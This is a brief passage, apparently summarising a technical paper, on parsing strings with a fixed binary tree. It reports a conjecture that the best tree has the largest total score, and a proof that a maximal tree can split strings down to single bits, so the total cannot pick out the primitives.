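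The syntax was still given, because they had decided in advance to cut each string into halves, quarters and so on, down to pieces of four symbols. Another tree could give different scores. They leave the choice of tree open, but conjecture that the right tree is the one with the largest total score. They also prove that some tree with the largest total divides the string down to single bits, so the total alone cannot identify the primitives.
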